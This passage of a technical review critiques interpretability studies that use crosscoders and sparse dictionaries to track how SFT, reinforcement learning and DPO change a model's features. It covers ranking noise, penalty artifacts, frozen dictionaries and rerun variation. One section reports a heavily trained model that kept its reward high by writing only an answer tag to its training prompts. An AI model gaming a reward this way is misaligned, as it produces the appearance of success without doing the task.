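The researchers attribute such differences solely to the training method, but the learning rate also differed. It was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, fifty times the 10⁻⁶ used for reinforcement learning. Each method may well need its own rate, but whatever the method, much larger updates will tend to move a model further from the base model, and sooner.

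In the finished models, most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT also left many features above 0.8, some of them near 1, and a smaller group near 0. Reinforcement learning left very few features at either end of the range. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together showed the same pattern.

To see when the differences arose, Shi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every fifth of an epoch, or roughly every 73 batches of 128 problems. They trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, for five per method. In each crosscoder, they ranked the features by NRN and kept the top 50.

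With SFT, many of the features in the first top-50 list were still there at later checkpoints, and some were in all five lists. With reinforcement learning, lists from consecutive checkpoints had almost no overlap until near the end of training, when it grew. Changes in a feature's rank between checkpoints were mostly small with SFT and much larger with reinforcement learning, where many features dropped out of the top 50. All three models showed this pattern. Overlap and rank change are both calculated from the same rankings, so the rank changes add detail but do not independently confirm the overlap result.

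### How features could keep their numbers

Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on three models at once to address the identity problem, since the same feature number can refer to unrelated features in the separate SFT and reinforcement-learning crosscoders. The five crosscoders within each method have the same problem. Shi and colleagues count the features these crosscoders share, but they don't give a rule for matching features or mention a common random seed or a shared starting point. The accompanying code may show how they matched the features.

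If the feature numbering were arbitrary and each crosscoder had 32,768 features, as in the recipe from Baek and Tegmark that Shi and colleagues followed, two top-50 lists would share 50 × 50 / 32,768 features on average, or about 0.08. This fits the reinforcement-learning result but not the high overlap for SFT, so something must have lined up the features across crosscoders, at least for SFT.

Using the same random seed could keep feature numbers consistent between separately trained crosscoders. *crosscoder model diff replication*, a public version of Anthropic's method, sets the seed to 49 before it draws the crosscoder's initial weights. Two crosscoders of the same size therefore start out identical, and if their training data are similar, feature 300 may end up with much the same role in both. Shi and colleagues do not report using this code or fixing a seed. If they did fix one, feature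 numbers should stay at least as consistent during reinforcement learning as during SFT, because reinforcement learning changes the model's activations less. Mismatched numbering would then be unlikely to explain the turnover.

Shi and colleagues may also have matched features by direction. As with other dictionaries, such matching is unreliable across seeds, and probably worst for weak features. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, when the training budget is small, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoders from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. If Shi and colleagues matched features this way, reinforcement learning could show low overlap just because its distinctive features are weak.

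The remaining possibility is that each crosscoder started as a copy of the previous one. In that case the numbers would carry over, but retraining would add some movement of its own. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous paper, retrained an ordinary dictionary on an unchanged base model and found that this alone moved its features.

### Whether the top 50 is mostly noise

Even with perfect matching, a list of the 50 highest values would contain 50 features whether or not any of them stood out. After reinforcement learning, nearly all features have an NRN close to 0.5, so a small error in one value can move a feature past hundreds of others in the ranking.

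Imagine a model that doesn't change at all between two checkpoints. Each of 32,768 features has a lasting NRN, and each new crosscoder adds some random error to it. If both parts follow bell curves, the expected overlap between the two lists depends on how much of the variation in NRN is lasting:

| Lasting share of the variation | Features expected in both top-50 lists |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 23 |
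| 99% | 41 |

If the lasting share were 50%, the lists would have almost nothing in common, even though the features had not changed. Even at 90%, more than half of the list would be replaced. Real NRN values have longer tails than a normal distribution, which makes the top of the ranking more stable, particularly after SFT, where many features have values far above the rest. A difference in how far the top features exceed the rest could therefore produce the contrast between the two methods, even if both change the model at an equally steady pace.

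Noise could also explain why the overlap under reinforcement learning grows late in training. If the model drifts steadily away from its base, the real differences would eventually outgrow the noise, and the overlap would rise. This would fit the gradual drift that Du and colleagues found with a fixed dictionary. Shi and colleagues instead think that reinforcement learning explores many candidate features before keeping some.

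One could separate these explanations by training two crosscoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint and counting how many of their top 50 features match. If they share only five features even though the model is identical, an overlap of five between checkpoints is not evidence of turnover. Shi and colleagues do not report such a control.

Some evidence suggests that the top features are not pure noise. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a copy trained on mathematics by GRPO with LoRA. They kept only the features that passed a cut-off for being specific to one model, and these features recurred across seeds. When both sides received identical activations, none of 12 trained crosscoders had any feature above the cut-off. For changes this small, a cut-off is better than a top-50 list because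 it can return no features.

A recurring feature need not matter to the task. Fujisawa and Kondo switched off the specific features on 100 examples and could not detect a larger effect on the task than from switching off random features of the same magnitude. In another control, both sides came from the base model but used different halves of the data. This control produced 50 to 200 times as many specific features as the comparison with the GRPO model, and these features recurred across seeds about as well. The cut-off therefore responds to any systematic difference between the two sides, including differences unrelated to mathematics.

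Reinforcement learning can still produce an important individual feature. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko et al., 2026) traces a model's newly learned tool use to one crosscoder feature. Calling a tool is a more distinct new behaviour than getting better at mathematics, so the feature behind it may be easier to find.

### Switching features on and off

Shi and colleagues also tested whether some features cause the improvement on other subjects. From each of five question sets, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They kept only the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on these questions in all five sets. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

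Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 13% to 56%. On two question sets not used to choose the features, turning them up corrected 23% to 33%.

Selecting the questions this way inflates these numbers. The base model starts at 0% and the tuned model at 100%, so any disturbance can only help the first and hurt the second. If a disturbance made the base model switch from its wrong answer to another at random, it would be right a third of the time on a question with four options. PIQA, one of the two new sets, has only two options, so every change in the base model's answer counts as a correction. Random switching could explain several of the smaller gains, but it is hard to explain the 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ this way. The study reports no comparison with random features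 turned up by the same amount, which would show how much of the gain is specific to the chosen features.

These experiments also provide no evidence about the timing. Shi and colleagues chose the features by how active they were in the final model rather than by NRN, and did not follow them through the five checkpoints.

### How the penalty invents model-specific features

The long tail of SFT features may be partly an artifact of the L1 sparsity penalty that Shi and colleagues used to train their crosscoder. This penalty grows in proportion to a feature's activation and decoder length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can make a feature appear to belong to one model when both models have it.

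Minder and colleagues call the simpler of two such errors complete shrinkage. Take a feature that has the same strength s in a model whenever it is active, and whose direction does not overlap with any other. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength w, that model's part of the loss is

(s − w)² + βw

The best choice is w = s − β/2, or zero if s is below β/2. With β = 2, the value that Shi and colleagues used, the crosscoder subtracts 1 from every strength:

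| True strength, base and tuned | Learned strength, base and tuned | True share in the tuned model | NRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 and 1.05 | 0 and 0.05 | 0.525 | 1.00 |

The second feature only became stronger during training and the third barely changed, but both look entirely new. A tiny change can move a faint feature near the threshold to the top of the ranking or remove it from the crosscoder, so shrinkage could also increase the turnover.

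The other error is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. Suppose the concept has a decoder length of 1 in each model. A single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of activation. Two features that are active on the same tokens, one for each model, also add a total of 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and each concept that the crosscoder splits produces one false feature near NRN 0 and another near NRN 1.

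SFT produced features at both of these ends, and Shi and colleagues infer that it introduces many new features and discards many old ones. Some of this may be decoupling. Baek and Tegmark found a possible sign of decoupling in distilled models, which learn by SFT from a stronger model's reasoning. Features specific to the distilled models fired where the model stops to correct itself, often at the word "wait", but some of the most base-specific features also fired on passages of reasoning. Baek and Tegmark think the base features respond only to the word, because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. That is plausible, but a concept split by decoupling could look much the same.

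To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a feature that seems to belong only to the tuned model, they take its contribution to that model, fₖdₖ₁, and find the multiple of it that best fits a target y in the base model. The multiple β̂ minimises

Σ ‖β̂fₖdₖ₁ − y‖²

over many tokens. They do this twice, and each time divide by the corresponding multiple for the tuned model. If y is the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, a high ratio means that the feature was there and the penalty shrank it away. If y is the base reconstruction, a high ratio means that other features are already representing the same thing. A feature counts as truly specific if the ratio for the error is below 0.2 and the ratio for the reconstruction is below 0.5.

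An L1 crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues found similar problems in Llama models and in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

To address this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of inputs. This removes the pressure that pushed short decoder directions towards zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because the two halves take up two of the fixed number of places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

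The choice between BatchTopK and an L1 penalty also affects whether the features explain the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked the most chat-specific features by relative decoder length and added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Ranking features by relative decoder length, as NRN does, is therefore a poor guide to which ones affect behaviour in an L1 crosscoder.

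Another remedy, from a note by Anthropic's interpretability team in Transformer Circuits Thread, is to reserve a small group of features for what the models share and give those features a lower penalty. This makes the remaining features easier to interpret.

Shi and colleagues used none of these corrections. The artefacts don't fully explain their results, since they analysed both training methods with the same kind of crosscoder and only SFT produced the long tail. SFT probably changes the model's features more, at least at these learning rates. It is still unclear how many of the changed features are new and how many are old ones that grew stronger. BatchTopK would not fully answer this, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

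### One crosscoder for all the checkpoints

Using a single crosscoder for the whole run would avoid the matching problem. Lindsey and colleagues note that the method works for any number of models. For one of the training runs in Shi and colleagues' study, the crosscoder would have an encoder and a decoder for each of six models (the base model and five checkpoints), with one shared list of features. Feature 300 would be the same feature in all six by construction, and its six decoder lengths would show when it grew or faded. Adding the other method's checkpoints to the same crosscoder would make decoder lengths directly comparable between SFT and reinforcement learning. Including text from several tasks would help the crosscoder find features that matter outside mathematics.

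Researchers have used this design for pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses one crosscoder to break down activations from several snapshots of a model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares decoder lengths between checkpoints. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to a correct answer by setting the feature's activation to zero at each checkpoint. This second measure is useful because a feature can have a long decoder vector but little influence on the output.

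A shared crosscoder computes one activation per feature for each token, using all the checkpoints together. If a feature's meaning narrows during training, as happened with the "firm" feature in SAE-Track, the crosscoder has to split it into two features or obscure the change.

An L1 penalty can also make a feature that grows gradually seem to appear suddenly. For example, if a feature's true strength rises from 0.6 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2 over six checkpoints, the crosscoder with β = 2 learns strengths of 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the feature seems to emerge at the fourth checkpoint. BatchTopK avoids this threshold, though it still has a cut-off for which features are active.

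The evidence from Shi and colleagues meets none of the four tests for a stage. It fails test 1 because the distinctive SFT features were already in place at the first checkpoint, so nobody can tell whether they arrived suddenly, and reinforcement learning shows no plateau before its late rise in overlap. It fails test 2 because the overlap and the rank shifts come from the same rankings. The pattern recurs in three models, but Shi and colleagues do not report repeating any run with another seed, so test 3 is unmet. The evidence fails test 4 because the top-50 cut-off, the L1 penalty and the gap in learning rates could each produce part of the pattern.

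## One fixed dictionary applied to thirteen checkpoints of reinforcement learning

When researchers compare the top features of separately trained crosscoders, they cannot easily tell whether the features changed or the matching failed. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by training one dictionary for a whole run of reinforcement learning. With that dictionary, the run looks like a smooth and fairly small change, without the constant turnover that the crosscoders suggested. But most of the change comes so early that we cannot tell from the checkpoints whether it was sudden.

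### From pooled activations to a drift score

In the main run, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved a checkpoint every 50 updates up to update 600, giving 13 checkpoints including the starting model. They call the starting model the base, but it was already instruction-tuned, so the run covers only a late part of post-training. An answer earned a reward only if it was numerically correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a LaTeX box.

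Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, begins by running prompts through all 13 copies and recording the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at layer 27 of a 28-layer model. They pool these activations and put them on a common scale:

x̃ = (x − μ)/s

Here μ is the mean of the whole pool and s is its root-mean-square size. Every checkpoint gets the same μ and s, so the differences between checkpoints survive the rescaling. The researchers then train one TopK dictionary on the pool, freeze it, and use it to encode every checkpoint. A feature's drift is its mean activation at the last checkpoint minus its mean activation at the start:

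Δ = ā(600) − ā(0)

Du and colleagues record how often each feature fires as well as its drift, because the same drift can come from a feature firing more often or more strongly. Suppose a feature fires at 0.6 on a tenth of the prompts at the start and on a fifth at the end. Its mean activation rises from 0.06 to 0.12, a drift of 0.06. A feature that fires on every prompt and rises from 0.30 to 0.36 has the same drift.

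*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* showed that retraining the dictionary at every checkpoint, as Xu and colleagues did in SAE-Track, moves features even when the model has not changed. Freezing the dictionary avoids this problem, but it works only if the old features still describe the new model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that the feature space stays relevant after fine-tuning, although the distribution of features changes. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely on this during training in *SAEPO*. They freeze a dictionary before reinforcement learning begins and use it to decide which tokens in an answer get credit. Average accuracy rose for all three models tested.

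*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes its frozen dictionary from the starting model alone, so the dictionary cannot add features that the model acquires later. Pooling gives the later checkpoints at least some influence on what the dictionary contains.

### A smooth curve and two scales of drift

Du and colleagues measure how much the set of active features changes by its Jaccard overlap with the starting model's set, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share 83% of their members, so describing the change as a turnover of about 28%, as they do, overstates it. Out of 32 active features, about 27 stay and five are replaced, and some of those five may have slipped only from 32nd place to 33rd.

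The smoothness of this curve is weaker evidence for gradual change than it looks, because the curve averages over many prompts. If the active set changed abruptly on each prompt, but at different updates for different prompts, the average would still fall smoothly.

The drift is larger in layers closer to the output. With separate dictionaries at five depths, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Around ten features account for most of the drift. The amplified ones fire on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. The suppressed ones fire on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in a problem. Training amplified similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

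As a check, Du and colleagues also picked out the features whose activation rose and fell with the reward, and most of these were again for line breaks and section marks. This analysis is not very independent, although they call it that, because over 13 checkpoints any two curves that both climb steadily will have a rank correlation close to 1.

The sizes of these drifts are harder to interpret, because a second table in the paper, which compares training runs, has much larger ones:

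| Feature | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| New reasoning steps | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| Problem entities and units | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

(REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement-learning method.) Even the smallest of these values is nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.060, so a difference in how hard the models trained is unlikely to fully explain the gap. The layer comparison used its own dictionaries, whose activations may not be on the same scale. Du and colleagues do not say, but one set of numbers may also come from activations before rescaling, or from generated text, where a feature for paragraph breaks has far more chances to activate.

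The values within each table can still be compared with one another, but the claim that the drift is small is weaker. A drift of 0.060 is far below the 0.5 that the researchers count as strong firing, while 0.81 is well above it. The 83% of active features that stay in place support the claim better.

Features drift in similar directions under different methods. Across GRPO, REINFORCE, the related method RLOO and a stronger GRPO set-up, the rank correlation between two runs' drifts averages 0.42 and is positive for every pair. GRPO and REINFORCE share about three quarters of their most suppressed features but fewer than half of their most amplified ones (Jaccard overlaps of 0.61 and 0.28), so the features that reinforcement learning suppresses seem more predictable than those it amplifies. In a mathematics model without instruction tuning, the suppressed features include those for garbled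 characters, leaked code and runaway line breaks, which almost any reward for correct answers would discourage.

### Right answers and readable answers

Du and colleagues scored every answer in three ways to find out whether the model got better at mathematics or only at presenting its answers. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers in the required wrapper, as the reward does. Lenient accuracy counts any correct answer, using the last number in the text if there is no wrapper. The tag-rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, right or wrong.

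They then steered the starting model with the amplified features at layer 27, at several strengths:

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

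The scores and their error bars are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If so, reinforcement learning raised the number of wrapped answers from 11 to 64 and strictly correct answers from 6 to 21, but answers correct in any form only from 33 to 37. Elsewhere in the paper, the same starting model has a lenient score of 0.300, or 36 answers correct in any form. The gain of 4 correct answers after 600 updates is therefore about as large as the difference of 3 between two evaluations of the starting model.

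In this table, steering at strength 10 recovers 114% of the gain in strict accuracy from reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract gives a figure of around 80% for the gain recovered, which matches no column in the table. Strength 10 was the best of four strengths the researchers tried, which inflates the result a little. But choosing the best of four cannot explain a rise from 11 wrapped answers to 72, and steering with random directions produced no such peak. Amplifying the features is enough to make the model present its answers in the rewarded form.

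This presentation effect carries over to other problems. A model trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was also tested on the harder MATH-500, where it gained 13 percentage points in strict accuracy but only 3 in lenient accuracy.

Du and colleagues conclude that short reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They sampled 64 answers from a mathematics model, before reinforcement learning, to each of 29 GSM8K problems that it had answered incorrectly before the training and correctly afterward. The model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of the samples were correct, far too many to be explained by luck.

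Another comparison in the paper fits this conclusion less well. Giving the untrained model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its GSM8K score from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760 without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614. The examples thus recover 97% of the gain from training on the easy set and 36% on the hard one. The rest of the gain may still come from abilities the model already had, since prompting is only one way to draw them out, but the evidence from 29 easy problems doesn't show this.

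### The arithmetic features

Besides the formatting features, Du and colleagues picked out a small set from the dictionary that seemed to be involved in arithmetic. To qualify, a feature had to be strong in the starting model's rare correct answers, respond more to hard problems than to trivial ones, grow during training on four benchmarks, and be prominent late in an answer.

Removing these features from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Scores on general knowledge and logic questions also barely changed. The paper reports GSM8K drops of 0.34 to 0.37 for four training methods, which would leave a model that started at 0.358 with almost no right answers. The researchers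 probably measured these drops with the more permissive scoring they used in some internal tests.

The reported experiments removed these features only from trained models. They show that arithmetic depends on the features, but the starting model may depend on them just as much. Forcing the features on in the starting model gained only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The features stay active while the trained model writes its answer, but fade as the starting model writes. If that is the important change, a drift score taken at the last token of the prompt will miss it, because the features have not yet faded.

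The arithmetic features also help interpret a run that seemed to collapse. In one heavily trained model, answers to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only an answer tag. On new problems, the same checkpoints wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features remained active. Anyone tracking only the length of training answers could easily have mistaken the change for a new stage.

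### Before update 50

Du and colleagues report that 86% of the amplification was over by update 50, and that formatting features made up most of that 86%. They say that features for reasoning content changed later, but they do not say how much later.

A gradual process can easily produce such a number. Suppose amplification approaches its final level exponentially, so that the share completed after t updates is

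1 − e^(−t/τ)

A share of 86% at update 50 gives τ = 50/ln(1/0.14), or about 25 updates. Now take another model in which nothing happens until update 20, when 86% of the change arrives at once. It stays at that level until update 50 and then follows the gradual curve:

| Update | Gradual | Jump at update 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0% |
| 30 | 69% | 86% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |

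The two models agree at every checkpoint that Du and colleagues saved. Saving one every five updates at the start would have added nine checkpoints and probably shown which model is right.

Rules for dating a change do not solve this problem. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) dates a change only if a measure crosses a threshold, with at least one checkpoint below it beforehand and at least two checkpoints afterwards. With a threshold of 70% of the total amplification, the main run would meet these conditions, and the change would be dated to update 50. That date would be sensible, but it would not show whether the change took one update or fifty.

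Measurements of behaviour at finer intervals suggest that much of the change happens inside this gap. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that over 85% of the improvement came within about 15 updates. They also trained a copy with a reward that checked only an answer's format, not whether it was right. The two copies improved together for the first 15 updates. After that, the format-only copy barely improved through update 100, while the other kept improving.

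This experiment is better evidence than timing alone that the early gain comes from format, since the second copy never learned which answers were correct. The share of the gain that format explains varies by model. Going by the final scores of Xin and colleagues, the format-only reward produced 91% of the ordinary reward's gain for the Qwen model, just under 60% for a Llama model and 44% for a Mistral model.

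Other kinds of training show the same order. In *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026), which trains a model to keep notes on long documents, the format was almost always right after a few updates, but the model learned only gradually when to stop reading. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) reports that format rewards levelled off early while correctness kept improving, and calls this a two-stage pattern.

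This order can arise without two separate stages. In the main run, strict accuracy was close to lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag-rate. At the start, ten extra points of tag-rate would have added 2.8 points to the reward, while ten extra points of lenient accuracy would have added only 0.9, because most correct answers had no wrapper. By the end, the same increases would have added 3.1 and 5.3 points. The incentive shifts continuously from format to correctness as the tag-rate rises. Li, Im and Li (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*. For models that use tools, the updates mostly improve the format when a model is worse at the format than at the task.

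The early period should therefore be shorter if the starting model already knows the format. Li and colleagues found this when they gave a model some training on the format beforehand. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied eight models in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* and describe two overlapping phases. Models first become surer of routine steps such as calculation and formatting, then vary their plans more. The first phase was short or absent in some stronger models. Du and colleagues started with a model that wrapped only 9% of its answers, so the burst of formatting in their run probably comes more from that mismatch than from reinforcement learning in general.

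### A plateau made by the learning rate

Late in the main run, accuracy stopped rising while almost half the answers still lacked a wrapper. The missing wrappers make saturation a doubtful explanation for the plateau. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, attributes such plateaus to saturation, meaning that training has already reinforced nearly all the success the base model was capable of.

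Du and colleagues blame the learning rate, which followed a cosine curve downwards. If it fell from its peak to zero over the 600 updates, the share of the total learning rate used up after a fraction x of the run is

x + sin(πx)/π

By this formula, the last 200 updates, a third of the run, received only 6% of the summed learning rate, which can explain why amplification flattened at the end. The first 50 updates received about 17%, or less if the learning rate had to warm up, but produced 86% of the amplification, so the schedule can't explain the steep rise at the beginning.

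The restart from the plateau, with 2,000 updates at a constant rate, brought the tag-rate to 0.983 and both strict and lenient accuracy to 0.408. The paper describes lenient accuracy as rising from 0.300, but its table gives 0.300 as the score of the starting model. This matters little because lenient accuracy had hardly changed between the starting model and the plateau.

If this test also had 120 problems, the continued model solved 49 and the starting model solved 36. Two independent samples of that size would differ by 13 or more about one time in twelve by chance. A problem-by-problem comparison might be more convincing, but the paper doesn't include one. The claim that longer training adds some real ability is plausible, but it rests on few problems.

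A constant learning rate can also distort a test of a plateau, because it can make training collapse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate peaked near update 200 and fell to almost no reward by update 280, while a cosine schedule avoided the collapse. The continuation's success shows that the plateau was not the model's limit, but a collapse like this one would not have shown that it was. Du and colleagues give no feature curves for the continuation, so it is unknown whether the slow gains in correctness came with new drift or more of the earlier drift.

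### What the dictionary could not see

The drift scores come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to write. If the prompts used Qwen's usual chat format, that token is the same for every problem, a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Plans for how the answer will look are easier to find at that position than the working of the problem, so the finding that reinforcement learning mainly changes formatting may partly reflect the choice of token.

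Choosing this token also makes the interpretation of the features less certain. The researchers trained the dictionary on final prompt tokens but named its features by the generated tokens that activate them. They report no separate reconstruction error for generated text. The steering result makes it unlikely that the labels are badly wrong for the amplified features, but it doesn't support the labels of the other features.

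Even on the pooled data, the dictionary leaves 52% of the variance unexplained. This share barely changes during training (it ends at 54%), so a worsening fit does not explain the drift. But the measurement misses over half of the variation in the activations, and that part could have changed abruptly or not at all. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives a reason to worry about the unexplained part. Detectors of whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data did worse on a dictionary's reconstruction, and recovered much of the lost signal from the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

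Pooling also makes the dictionary less likely to learn features that exist at only a few checkpoints. A feature that fires on 5% of prompts at all 13 checkpoints is active in 5% of the dictionary's training data. If it exists only at the last two checkpoints, the figure is 0.8%, and if it exists only in the starting model, 0.4%. The dictionary is therefore least reliable for features that appear late or vanish early, the ones that would matter most to a theory of stages.

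Freezing the dictionary also does not guarantee that another dictionary would find the same features. Du and colleagues trained several dictionary designs on the same activations and compared the directions of the most amplified features. The best matches between sparse designs had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to call two features the same. Every design showed the same general pattern of more formatting and less content.

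With this method, a new feature should be inactive in the starting model and active later. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, with target features known by construction, to test whether reinforcement learning can create such features, but they report no results from it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) has a suitable task for this test. Its models rewrite strings of symbols and are rewarded only for the right format and final symbol, so any valid strategy beyond the primitive steps must arise during post-training. A pooled dictionary trained on closely spaced checkpoints from such a run could show whether a new strategy is accompanied by a new feature.

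The main run fails test 1 because most of the change falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, with no plateau before it. It does not meet test 2 either. The tag-rate, which is measured separately from the drift, also rose quickly, but a gap of 50 updates is too wide to show that the two changed together. For test 3, the direction of the drift recurs across training methods, but no reported results compare its timing across reruns of the same recipe. The late plateau fails test 4 because the learning rate produced it. The early burst largely passes, since it appears in mean activations and is far too large for the learning-rate schedule to explain.

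## Comparing the change from training with the change from a rerun

Freezing the dictionary lets us match features across checkpoints, but it doesn't show how much of a feature's drift would recur in a rerun. Two runs of the same recipe that differ only in their random seed end with different weights. If they end about as far from each other as either is from the base model, we can learn little about what the recipe does by comparing a single run with the base model.

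*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much time can be lost by checking the variation between reruns late. Its researchers were training models to reason in Greek, and accuracy did not improve. They spent weeks building five more training sets before they reran one recipe with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any difference they had been trying to explain. They estimated that detecting even the largest of those differences would have taken about 11 runs per recipe. Yet all three runs reasoned in Greek equally consistently, so the variation between reruns needs to be checked separately for each measure.

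### From co-activation to a rerun band

Chen and colleagues made this comparison for sparse features. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call functions (to write commands that other software can run) and read every copy with dictionaries trained only on the base model. For 500 passages of general text, they recorded the features active at the last token in layers 14 and 22. The link between feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22 has the weight

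wᵢⱼ = mean of zᵢzⱼ over the 500 passages

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two activations. (Only the 2,000 largest products from each passage count.) The 10,000 heaviest links, or edges, form the model's co-activation graph. An edge shows that two features tend to be active together, not that one drives the other.

The displacement between two models is

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

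If training replaces x of the 10,000 edges, D is 2x/(10,000 + x), so replacing 300 edges gives a D of 0.058. The rerun band is the range of D across all pairs of runs of the same recipe, so four runs give six values of D.

| Training | Between reruns | From base to run | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen, 29 updates | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
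| DPO, Qwen, 12 updates | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen, 29 updates | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen, 60 updates | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen, 100–300 updates | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The fifth SFT run on Qwen is an earlier one that does not count towards the band.)

SFT replaced about 300 edges, and two SFT runs differed by 175 to 194 edges. The change is clearly larger than the rerun band on both models, but a good part of the change in any one run is specific to that run. The SFT and DPO runs in the table used LoRA. When Chen and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights with SFT, the change in the graph was about five times as large, at 0.31, and again well above its rerun band of 0.095 to 0.126.

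The SFT result may be partly due to the narrow training set, which had only 900 examples of function calls. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training biases a model's activations even on unrelated text. After training on cake recipes, for example, the change in activations on the first few tokens of any text corresponded to words such as "cake". SFT on a broad mixture of data might bias activations less.

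### Why four reruns prove so little

The SFT displacement is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. But with only four reruns, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/5, no matter how large the displacement is.

If training changes the graph no more than rerunning does, the base model is one more run among k + 1. A run is the odd one out if every distance involving it is larger than every distance not involving it. At most one run can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third run G, A would be further from G than C is, and C would be further from G than A is, which is impossible. So if the runs are interchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one out, at most 1/(k + 1). With k = 3, having six pairwise distances does not lower this limit below 1/4, because they all come from the same four runs.

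Reaching p ≤ 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 with SFT, and all 20 ended outside the band, which gives p ≤ 1/21. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 updates, all four SFT runs had moved further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight runs to SFT and four to DPO, and only two put the four runs that moved furthest under the same recipe, so the p-value is at most 2/70, or 1/35.

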